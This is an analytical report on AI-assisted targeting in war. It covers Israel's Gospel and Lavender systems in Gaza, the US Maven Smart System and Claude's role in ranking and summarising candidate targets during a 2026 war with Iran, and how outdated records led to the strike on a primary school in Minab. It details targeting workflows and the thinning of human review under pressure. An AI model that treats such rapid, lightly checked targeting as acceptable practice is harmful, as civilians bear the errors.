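The Israeli military itself said that Gospel uses automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace" and works by improving intelligence material, in a statement of 2 November 2023 quoted by +972 Magazine. A senior intelligence official added that the resulting strikes were precise, causing great damage to the enemy and minimal damage to non-combatants. In reply to the +972 article, the military said that it follows international law and attacks only military targets, and that Hamas uses civilians as human shields.

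On the day the Lavender story appeared, The Washington Times (2024) reported the Israeli military's statement that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. The Guardian printed the military's full response as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). In it, the military said that information systems are merely tools for analysts, who must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own additional restrictions. It said that what the journalists called a system was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed organisations, not a list of people it had confirmed as lawful targets. It also said that officers had to weigh the expected military advantage of each strike against the expected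 civilian harm. The military rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

GZERO Media noted that the military, in a statement to CNN, did not deny that Lavender exists. Days later, according to UPI (2024), military spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets.

Both sides accept that the military kept a database on suspected militants and that analysts used it when identifying targets. They disagree about whether the software predicted who was a militant, and about how much checking followed. Their accounts of the checking differ partly because the military's statement sets out what its directives require of analysts, while B. described what he did on his shifts. Both accounts could be accurate if officers did not follow the directives, or if commanders relaxed them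 early in the war. The military has also stressed that AI tools never selected targets autonomously and that commanders decided on every strike. B. also said that a person approved each target, and that this took 20 seconds.

### Anonymous officers and documents

Much of the evidence about speed is on the record. Kochavi gave his figures in an interview, and the military announced the 15,000 strikes and described Gospel's purpose. For Lavender, the 37,000 names, the 10% error rate and the 20 seconds come from officers whom Abraham did not name. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a 2024 paper from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, judges that the evidence points to a use of AI that was "more about speed than accuracy". It adds that outsiders cannot fully test the reports without access to the systems.

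Later coverage provides less independent confirmation than its volume suggests. The Conversation notes that the Guardian's original story on Lavender used the same sources as +972. The film *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, premiered in Venice in September 2026 and is based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers. Abraham and Szor say they had already published some of that testimony in their articles, so the film adds witnesses but is not a wholly separate inquiry.

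The day after the film's premiere, the IDF (Israel Defense Forces) said that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. In a longer rebuttal, covered in i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), it described the witnesses as junior intelligence personnel who misrepresented how it approves strikes. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, also doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe.

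The Guardian, which produced the film, answered that some of the interviewees took part in several stages of the process, including final approval. It also said it had checked their testimony against leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources. These checks make it unlikely that the testimony was invented, but readers cannot tell from the answer which claims the documents support. A document could confirm the number of names on a list without showing how long an officer looked at each one.

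Legal and human rights researchers have mostly built on the published accounts. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza, including Lavender and Gospel, rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that concludes Lavender violates international humanitarian law. If the 20-second reviews happened as B. described, it is hard to see how they met the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, especially since a few dozen more reviewers could have allowed longer reviews. If the short reviews were one officer's habit, or lasted only a few weeks, the case against the system as a whole is weaker.

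The military could narrow the dispute by publishing how often its analysts rejected a name. A rejection rate near 10% would suggest that they caught many of the errors, while a rate near zero would support B.'s description of himself as a stamp. As of 7 December 2026, when the Guardian put the film online, the military had not said how often officers overrode the AI tools' recommendations or how many civilians and combatants the disputed strikes had killed, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026).

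## 2017 to February 2026: Maven and the pace of the first strikes on Iran

American officials have publicly praised the speed of their targeting software, the Maven Smart System, in testimony to Congress and at a conference held by its maker, Palantir, whereas the Israeli officer who described 20-second reviews spoke anonymously. The American officials have given far more detail about how quickly Maven moves a target towards a strike than about how anyone checks the target.

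### From drone video to a targeting platform

Project Maven began in April 2017 as an effort to search drone video. In testimony to a House subcommittee, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer recalled analysts spending sixteen-hour days in front of video feeds (Stanley, *Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). Maven's engineers trained computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, to pick out cars and people. But Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, and his backers meant from the outset to use AI for targeting people and objects, according to *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson.

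The first algorithms went to Somalia and worked badly, Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The software judged each video frame separately, so its markings flickered, and it marked so much that the analysts soon stopped using it. They tried again after the project sent someone who understood their work. Eventually an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human had noticed.

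Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir then built the display that became the Maven Smart System. From 2020, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment force based in North Carolina, turned it into a targeting tool through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an evening in the summer of 2020 when a program scanned satellite images and flagged a decommissioned tank as a possible target for soldiers to confirm. After they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The corps' first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), but by 2022 the system was central to how the corps chose targets.

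The exercises also changed what the developers were trying to speed up. In a talk transcribed in Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, Stanley recalled an operations centre full of whiteboards and PowerPoint slides, where people could not keep up with the detections. He concluded that "the real issue isn't AI. The real issue is workflow." From then on the developers worked on every step between a detection and a strike, including those where people check targets.

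By 2024 the version of Maven at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The sources include satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around a possible target, and the same screen shows which aircraft or launchers could reach it. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered that Maven become a permanent budgeted programme, and by May it had over 50,000 users.

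Manson told Hendrix that Maven's developers counted six points in the decision cycle where a human took part. With the Maven Smart System, computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one the human was becoming a supervisor. Commanders still made the final decision to strike. Her reporting dates from 2023 and 2024, before language models were widely used on the system, so computers may have taken over more of the cycle since then.

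### The workflow Stanley demonstrated

On 12 March 2026, less than two weeks into the war with Iran, Stanley showed Palantir's customers how a target moves through Maven. The steps in Flecto's transcript and notes are these:

1. The user looks at a map that combines the data feeds, and the software marks a vehicle in live video.
2. The user left-clicks, right-clicks and left-clicks again, and the detection, in Stanley's word, "magically" enters the targeting workflow.
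3. It appears as a card on a target board, whose columns include deliberate targets, dynamic targets, strikes in execution and completed strikes. Each column involves a different kind of decision.
4. The software compares available aircraft and weapons by criteria such as flight time, fuel and munitions, and recommends a match. In the demonstration the best match was 4 minutes 23 seconds from the target.
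5. The user picks an option and sends the order from the same screen.
6. After the strike, the screen shows a damage assessment. In the example it recorded the target as more than 95% destroyed, with no collateral damage.

Stanley said that the work had once taken hours and required eight or nine separate systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right". He wanted to end that, and copying coordinates between programs does waste time and introduce errors. But every handover also put the file in front of another person, who might have recognised the place. Using a single screen removes some of these unplanned checks, so commanders who want to keep them have to schedule them.

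Stanley did not mention vetting, the no-strike list or legal review. This omission is weak evidence about practice, because the talk lasted ten minutes and its audience had come to hear about software. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), reprinted from the Washington Post, reports that the usual human vetting, legal review and sign-off also apply to targets that AI proposes. Maven can carry a target through those stages, but the demonstration was fast because the software did the finding and matching. Stanley did not discuss how long a lawyer or an analyst should spend on a card.

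The example also made the system look better than a harder case would have. Live video shows what a vehicle is and where it is, but video of a warehouse roof may not reveal that the building has become a clinic.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency is that the 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the US cell that handled time-critical targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people in its cell instead of more than 2,000. The claim comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise in June 2023.

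The claim is narrower than many retellings of it. The corps achieved the result in exercises, against practice targets. The comparison covers only fleeting targets, not the slower work of establishing what a fixed building is used for. It also measures how much a cell can process, not how often either group chose the wrong targets. Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, has cited a smaller gain for a broader job. He said a classified study had found that staff could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower, according to The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*.

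Much of the saving probably comes from clerical work. Cukor told an interviewer in March 2026 that, before such software, his people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If that split held for a two-hour check, the analysis would take less than four minutes, and software that collected the data instantly could save nearly two hours without shortening the analysis. CSIS likewise holds that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour. Cukor's percentages are a founder's estimate, though, and collection and analysis overlap more than he suggests, because an analyst who looks for a second source sometimes finds that it contradicts the first.

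Army leaders also wanted firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting the targets they dismissed as well as the ones they chose. If 20 people shared that work equally, with one person per decision, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That might be enough time to reject a duplicate or confirm a tank in open desert, but not to find out who uses a building.

Estimates of daily capacity are larger still. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran part of Maven, told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. The starting figure seems low. The Economist estimates that there were around 1,300 offensive sorties on the first day of serious fighting in both 1991 and 2003. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft and may hit several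 targets or none, but forces flying on that scale surely had more than 100 targets. Planners had months to prepare the opening of both wars, so the official was probably describing how many targets the old process could handle in continuing operations. Kochavi's figure of 50 targets a year in Gaza exaggerated the effect of Israel's software in much the same way.

### How well Maven recognises objects

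The public figures on Maven's accuracy are old. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated in March 2026 showed Maven identifying objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%.

These numbers measure image recognition, such as telling a tank from a truck. They do not measure how many of Maven's proposed targets were unlawful or mistaken, and as reported they do not separate objects the software missed from objects it labelled wrongly. That distinction matters because mislabelling a bus as a launcher could kill its passengers, while missing a launcher means the attacker loses an opportunity. The figures also do not cover errors from outdated records, because the software can outline a building perfectly and still attach the wrong function to it.

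The software has since changed considerably. Soldiers told Probasco's team that when shifting weather degraded an algorithm, they worked with its developers to improve it, and the project ran on 90-day cycles of development and testing. CSIS reports that performance has, by all accounts, improved dramatically. An officer told The Economist that systems like Maven tend to be better than a harried human analyst at identifying civilian objects. These claims are believable given how far computer vision has advanced, but none comes with a new accuracy rate. Without one, we shouldn't assume either that Maven still fails four times in ten or that the problem is solved.

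Some evidence about outcomes exists for the earliest version of Maven. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia rose when the US military introduced AI into its targeting there, and found no evidence that the technology reduced harm. The increase by itself does not show that the algorithms caused it, because other things, such as the number of strikes or the rules for approving them, can also raise civilian harm. But it counts against the promise that better recognition would protect civilians automatically.

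According to The Economist, commanders attach a confidence level to each target, based on the underlying data. Such scores can be badly wrong. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting program, separate from Maven, was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. The general who disclosed this attributed the errors to training on the wrong data.

Manson also met an Army artillery targeter who was at first sceptical of Maven but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. GZERO Media (2026) presents this as a sign that cross-checking is eroding. It may be, though a careful reviewer of a mostly sound list would also accept nearly everything. The Army could test which explanation is right by adding known errors to the queue during exercises and counting how many its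 targeters reject.

### The pace in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including a primary school in the southern town of Minab, which they hit by mistake. By 11 March they had hit 5,500 targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes a White House count of 8 April, which put the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defence targets. The daily averages in the table are calculated from these totals.

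| Part of the US campaign | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | over 1,000 | 1 | about 1,000 |
| To 11 March | about 4,500 | 11 | about 410 |
| Rest of the 38 days | about 7,500 | 26 | about 290 |
| Whole period | over 13,000 | 38 | about 340 |

The first day was exceptional. Over the whole period, the American average was lower than the 429 a day that Israel reported for its first 35 days in Gaza, and about 7% of the 5,000 a day that the geospatial agency's official thought possible. If his estimate was even roughly right, aircraft, munitions, commanders' choices or the checking of targets must have kept the pace of the campaign well below the rate at which the software could propose targets.

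Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had enabled the 13,000 strikes and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Later in the same statement, he said the time needed to synchronise targeting in CENTCOM's region had fallen from weeks to hours. The two claims are compatible if the seconds refer to single steps, such as searching data, and the hours to the whole coordination process. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads CENTCOM, also said AI tools could turn processes that once took hours or days into seconds. He added that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

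In Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson said that classified use of Maven rose by 89% from one month to the next and that language models on the system processed about 20 billion tokens on the busiest day. Tokens are the fragments of text that such models read and write. The Pentagon would not give specific examples of what its staff had used the models for in Iran, so the figure could reflect target lists, translated intercepts, logistics reports or all of these.

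### What Claude did inside Maven

Most of that language-model work ran on Claude, a model made by Anthropic. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and Anthropic's models powered Maven's language features when the war began. Hours before the attack, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude because of a dispute with Anthropic over limits on how the model could be used, but the Pentagon could not remove it that quickly.

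Press accounts of Claude's role seem to contradict each other. A Washington Post passage of 4 March, quoted by Reece (2026), reported that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets, issued precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. A week later, the Post's text in The Philadelphia Inquirer attributed the same three functions to Maven alone. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026), listed "target identification" among Claude's uses. The New York Times (2026), however, reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" and works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

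The technical descriptions resolve most of the disagreement. The Economist reports that the military used Claude inside Maven to some extent, but not for geospatial tasks such as identifying objects. Computer-vision models did that, and the records of fixed sites came from intelligence databases. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls Claude an add-on, a sophisticated interface that helps coordinate the other parts, and notes that Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than any large language model. A former Maven technology chief, cited by CSIS, said that language models could take in thousands of detections from the vision models, find patterns in them over time and help analysts develop courses of action. According to Klare, commanders could ask the combined system for lists of sites such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked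 by strategic importance.

The evidence best supports the view that Claude helped to select, rank and summarise candidate targets, but did not detect them or make the formal decisions. For example, if an officer asked for the most important missile stores in a province, the software would search the records and Claude would return a ranked list with a short summary of each. An observer could describe this as Claude suggesting targets, or could say that it created none, because the sites were already on file and an officer still had to nominate them.

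This role still substantially affects the person checking a target. Whoever sets the order of a list decides what a busy officer looks at first. A fluent summary of an outdated record may also be more persuasive than the record itself, where the officer might at least notice the date of the last review. Air Force Times also reports that Claude drafted automated legal justifications for strikes, though the other accounts do not mention this. If so, a lawyer would have started from a finished argument in favour of the strike.

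None of this establishes what Claude did for any particular target. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the Minab school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but Maven could make such a recommendation from a database query, without any language model.

### How many checkers 1,000 targets a day would need

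A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour. Suppose that checking one target properly takes a team two hours, in which it compares the record with recent imagery, searches the no-strike list and queries the agency responsible for the record. The number of teams at work at any moment is then the number of targets arriving per hour multiplied by the hours each check takes:

42 targets per hour × 2 hours per target = 84 teams

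With three-person teams and two 12-hour shifts, the command would need about 500 analysts for this task alone. The two hours are an assumption, and the number of analysts changes in proportion to it.

| Targets per day | Teams needed at 2 hours each | Teams needed at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 340 (38-day average) | 29 | 3 |
| 1,000 (first day) | 84 | 7 |
| 5,000 (claimed capacity) | 417 | 35 |

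Suppose the command has only 50 teams. They finish 25 checks an hour while 42 targets arrive, so the backlog grows by about 17 an hour. After a day, 400 targets are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 16 hours even if no more arrive. The commander can accept that some strikes will come late or find 34 more teams, or the teams can cut each check from two hours to 72 minutes, which would prevent the backlog.

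Shortening the check is easier than delaying strikes or adding analysts, because nobody has to announce it. Late strikes are reported at the morning briefing, and new analysts need training and clearances. Critics fear that human checks will become either a bottleneck or a formality. Both can result from the same shortage of analysts, and a force under pressure will tend to let a slow check become a formality.

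Software can ease the shortage if it speeds up checking targets as well as proposing them. If Maven put last month's imagery and the no-strike entry beside every record, a proper check might take 20 minutes instead of two hours, and 14 teams could keep up with the first day's pace. Stanley made a similar argument when he said the best team would combine humans and machines. But the published gains are mostly in finding targets and matching them to weapons. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the military currently uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

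A person familiar with US targeting told the Post that the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed the Defense Intelligence Agency analysts working at CENTCOM. The military was sending in more analysts to vet targets as conditions changed, but an official told The Economist that CENTCOM's civilian-harm team was down to a third of its earlier staff.

### Targets prepared years in advance

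Many of the targets had been on file for years, which is a serious objection to this arithmetic because it treats them all as if they were identified on the day of the strikes. A former senior defence official told the Post that the United States had developed plans and targets for a war with Iran for decades. Israel brought its own bank of thousands of Iranian targets to the joint planning. A commander can launch 1,000 missiles in a day at 1,000 buildings that analysts examined one by one over many months, so the rate of strikes does not show how quickly analysts checked the targets.

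The objection has strong numerical support. At two hours each, 1,000 checks take 2,000 team-hours, which one team working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, could complete in a year. On this view, the first day in Iran showed good preparation, and critics are wrong to measure the time spent checking each target by dividing 24 hours by 1,000, which gives 86 seconds.

But a target's use can change after it is checked, as with the warehouse that became a clinic. Three people who know the US vetting process told the Post that, given the speed and scale of the operation, older targets may not have been vetted again. According to The New York Times, intelligence officers are supposed to verify old data with newer imagery, but sometimes do not when events move fast, as in the opening days of a war. Preparing targets in advance therefore means that most of the vetting is done early, but a second,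 shorter check remains for the weeks before the attack.

There was time for that second check. If it took half an hour per target, nine teams working eight-hour days could have checked 1,000 fixed sites in a week. The United States and Israel chose the date of the attack, so they had some control over how much time their analysts had. The pace of the strikes alone would not easily explain a failure to recheck an old fixed site on the first day. It would more likely mean that nobody had ordered the recheck, or that staff were busy with something else.

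The people who would have rechecked old targets may have been busy with new ones. The US added hundreds of locations to its target list in the weeks just before the attack, according to the Post, at a time when Maven was suggesting and ranking candidates. Fast software could in this way weaken the checking of old targets that it had no part in proposing. This is plausible, but none of the officials quoted has said that it happened.

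The objection also weakens as a campaign goes on. After the first day, US forces struck some 12,000 more targets in 37 days, or about 13 or 14 an hour. Some were surely sites prepared in advance. Others were launchers and units that had moved, or places that analysts identified only once the war had begun, and any check of those had to happen between discovery and strike. At two hours each, checking all 12,000 from scratch would have kept about 27 teams busy around the clock, or roughly 160 people on two shifts. The New York Times reports that the two main intelligence agencies involved have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the regional commands, so the task looks demanding but feasible.

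RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says it remains unclear how much humans oversaw the AI-enabled functions used in Iran. Manson told Hendrix that the military could show its decisions were adequately vetted only by disclosing how long it spends on each one and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target. The White House count sorts the 13,000 targets by type, so it doesn't show how long analysts had studied each one.

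## February to July 2026: the strike on the school in Minab

On the first day, US forces struck a building that had been on file for years. Analysts had reviewed the site several times, and in 2019 one noticed that it seemed to have become a school. Most of what reporters have learned about the file comes from anonymous officials, and no official findings had appeared by early December 2026.

### From naval compound to school

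The Shajareh Tayyebeh ("Good Tree") primary school stood in Minab, a town in south-eastern Iran about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. Its building was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. According to the Associated Press, over 30 schools share the name and serve families closely tied to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils in Minab were children of officers at the base next door, and others came from the town.

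Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the building and the base, according to satellite images examined by The New York Times. Watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls turned blue and pink. The Washington Post's analysis, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area is visible in Google Earth images from as early as 2017. Staff could also have found the school without satellite images. Albergotti (2026) points out in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the school had its own website and that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

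The Revolutionary Guard stayed next door to the school. AP places the school and the base inside the same outer wall, which doesn't rule out a fence between them. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that Admiral Cooper of CENTCOM testified in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. An active missile base is a military objective, but that doesn't make every building on the site one. A record that correctly identified the compound as military could therefore still be wrong about the school.

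A clinic on the same site changed hands in a similar way. The Post dates the walls around it to 2022. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) dates them to about 2024 and reports that the clinic opened in 2025 and was struck in the attack. If planners targeted the clinic separately, their list had at least two outdated entries for this compound, though no official has said so.

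### A record that kept its old label

Each record in the target database has one agency responsible for updating it. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for this building's record was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) or CENTCOM's intelligence staff.

Accounts differ on how the military had classified the school. One person familiar with the strike told the Post that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. A second person knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area, but could not say whether the missile had hit the wrong building or whether officials had mistaken the school for the depot. The Decoder reports that the old record classified the building as a naval facility. The first and third accounts suggest that the record was wrong. Under the second, the military may instead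 have confused neighbouring buildings, although later reporting has not supported this.

The record may have become outdated partly because the DIA had other priorities. According to The New York Times, the agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea, and Iran's navy had not been a top priority. President Trump then made the navy one of the war's main targets, so planners needed records that the agency had had less reason to keep current.

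In *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official told Lowell that specialists usually designate a building as a target years in advance, with layers of oversight, but that nobody necessarily reviews it again until the military considers a strike. Detecting a change to the building after the first review may therefore depend on a single late check.

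Former military leaders told Albergotti that the compound would have been a deliberate target, and that human reviewers normally check such targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks odd, the reviewers ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images. The former leaders were describing common practice and did not know whether anyone had requested such a comparison for Minab.

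### The morning of 28 February

The first bombs fell on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. When the news reached Minab, the school's staff decided to send the children home and began calling parents. State media announced at 10:15 that schools across the country were closing.

The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45, but most of the detailed testimony places it about half an hour later. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who survived, gives the time as around 11:16 in the casualty record compiled by Airwars (2026). An Iranian news site gives 11:20. Abdollah Karyanipak, the father of two pupils, told the Post that he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting at the front door when the attack began. He spoke in the presence of a local media organisation with government ties. Many bereaved parents said they had 30 minutes' notice or less. Teachers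 stayed to hand over the children, and parents were arriving when the missiles hit.

Zakeri said the first missile hit the school steps and a second hit the building less than a minute later. Airwars counts at least two, while a spokesman for Iran's education ministry said there were three. Just Security, an American law and policy site, also counts three, but for the whole compound. Karyanipak heard three or four large explosions. AP could not establish how many munitions hit the school. The counts may differ partly because a witness at the school gate would also have heard the missiles that hit the base.

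Video that The New York Times verified shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school. It does not show the missile that hit the school, but the United States was the only country in the war using Tomahawks. The damage suggests that the missiles hit where planners had aimed them, and that the error therefore lay in the choice of aimpoint rather than in the weapon. Defense One (2026) quotes the Times's finding that precision strikes hit at least six Guard buildings along with the school. Four buildings in the base collapsed completely, and two others had impact points at the centre of their roofs.

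The death toll is still uncertain, and estimates vary fairly widely. The early figures came from Iranian officials and state media. They were quoted by the Times, in Ali and Stewart's *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (2026), and in Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The later figures are based on identifying the victims one by one.

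| Who gave the figure | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, March | not given | 150 students |
| Iranian officials, March | at least 175 | most of the total |
| Iranian state media, quoted by CNN in July | 182 | 168 |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, June to October | 157 to 168 | at least 123 |

The prosecutor's count and Airwars' minimum are the most reliable. The prosecutor lowered an earlier official total of 168 after DNA tests, even though Iran's government had an interest in a high number and had already used that figure in much of its messaging. His count includes 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from the clinic's pharmacy and an unborn child. The building had boys on the ground floor and girls above, although many reports call it a girls' school. Airwars reached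 nearly the same total using names and family relationships. All the children it identified were 13 or younger.

Even at the lower figure, the strike probably killed more civilians than any other American military error since 1991, when US forces bombed a shelter in Iraq and killed over 400 people.

### March: Trump blames Iran, and investigators find old data

On 5 March, Reuters reported that US military investigators believed American forces were probably responsible. Two days later Trump told reporters on Air Force One, "It was done by Iran," with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth standing beside him. Hegseth said only that the Pentagon was investigating.

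Trump's claim came from the CIA, according to two people familiar with the matter. They told Lowell that the agency had first advised him that the missile was not American, because its fins seemed too low for a Tomahawk. Videos from other angles showed within 24 hours that this was wrong. It isn't clear when Trump heard of the correction. On 9 March he seemed to accept that the missile was a Tomahawk but suggested, incorrectly, that Iran might have some.

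By then the military had better evidence. Three sources told Cohen that the first two stages of the military's damage assessment were complete within a week of the strike and indicated that the United States was responsible.

On 11 March, The New York Times reported the preliminary finding of the military's inquiry, citing officials and others briefed on it. CENTCOM officers had created the strike coordinates from outdated DIA data that coded the school building as a military target. Investigators did not yet know how the old data had reached CENTCOM, or whether the DIA had newer information. They were also examining the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery, and investigating whether AI had played a part, which became the main dispute in September.

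For a finding that rests on anonymous sources, this one has strong support. The Post confirmed the preliminary finding with a US official and a person familiar with the targeting. Ali and Stewart had two sources for the claim that the intelligence was outdated, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* cites two US officials, one of whom called the strike "colossal negligence". The outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, but satellite images of the building over time support the same explanation.

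The first failure was therefore in target development, where an analyst must check that the existing description of a building is current. CENTCOM's officers then also had a duty to check what the DIA sent them. Wes Bryant, a former targeting adviser at the Pentagon, told The Intercept that working from old images is common, but they are only a starting point. Targeting staff should corroborate them with other intelligence and establish, as close to real time as possible, what the site is and which civilians are there. A recent look at the building on a school morning might have shown children in the yard.

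The no-strike list should also have protected the school. Military experts told Albergotti that planners would have taken the building off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school. Bryant told AP that when he worked at the Pentagon, people there knew the no-strike list was out of date, and that work on updating it stopped after Hegseth cut the office responsible. The published accounts don't establish whether the school was on the no-strike list. Either the people responsible for that list failed to keep it current, or the school was on it and someone failed to compare the two lists or ignored the match.

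The Times recalled a similar error from 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had used outdated maps and wrongly concluded that the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. CENTCOM may similarly have relied on the DIA's label for the Minab site while the DIA expected CENTCOM to check it, but investigators had not established this as of March.

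### June: the analyst's note from 2019

Coverage focused on old data until June, when it shifted to information that never reached the people who needed it. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst had noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets. At least one other intelligence database also lacks such a link.

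A US official with knowledge of the inquiry gave AP a similar account. The official said one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago, but the discovery did not spread widely enough among staffs and agencies to reach the people developing targets.

The analyst did the hard part by recognising that a naval building had become a school, but the target record was not corrected. The analyst's note was in a separate system, and a person or a program had to transfer it. Nobody has reported whether the analyst filed a change request for the target record or knew that the building was listed as a target.

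According to the Los Angeles Times, staff reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator from Virginia, went further in a letter to Hegseth, writing that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". A review could mean anything from a glance at an image to a full examination of the building's function, so the two may be describing different things. Under the military's five-year schedule for revalidating target graphics, about two routine reviews would have been due between 2016, when the school had its own entrances, and the strike.

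The age of the imagery makes these missed chances harder to explain. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the images were seven years old. That would date them to about 2019, some three years after the fence and new entrances appeared and two years after the play area was visible on Google Earth. If the figure is right, even the outdated images showed a converted site, and newer ones would have helped only if the person examining them asked what the building was for.

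Albergotti partly defends the reviewers, arguing that the changes were subtle and that someone who did not compare newer images with older ones had little reason to doubt the military label. A fence and a painted yard can look unremarkable from above, especially to an analyst who starts from a file labelled "naval facility". But comparing images over time is a normal part of the work, and the analyst in 2019 noticed the difference.

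It is still unclear whether the target went through formal vetting, which is optional, although CENTCOM did review targets before the war. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. Even with vetting, the school could have stayed on the list, because an agency's staff could have voted to concur without ever opening the tool that held the 2019 note.

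### July: the warnings that commanders passed over

In early July, CNN reported the most serious allegation so far, citing three anonymous sources who said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes these warnings as alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform that repeatedly prompted users to re-verify old intelligence. Two of CNN's sources said that commanders approved the strikes anyway for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

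As described, the alerts warned that the information was old but did not identify the building as a school. An alert that appeared beside hundreds of targets would have been easy to treat as a formality. Before July, it was possible to believe that the commanders had trusted a record without knowing its age. If CNN's sources are right, they don't have that excuse, because the software had flagged the record as old and prompted them for a new check.

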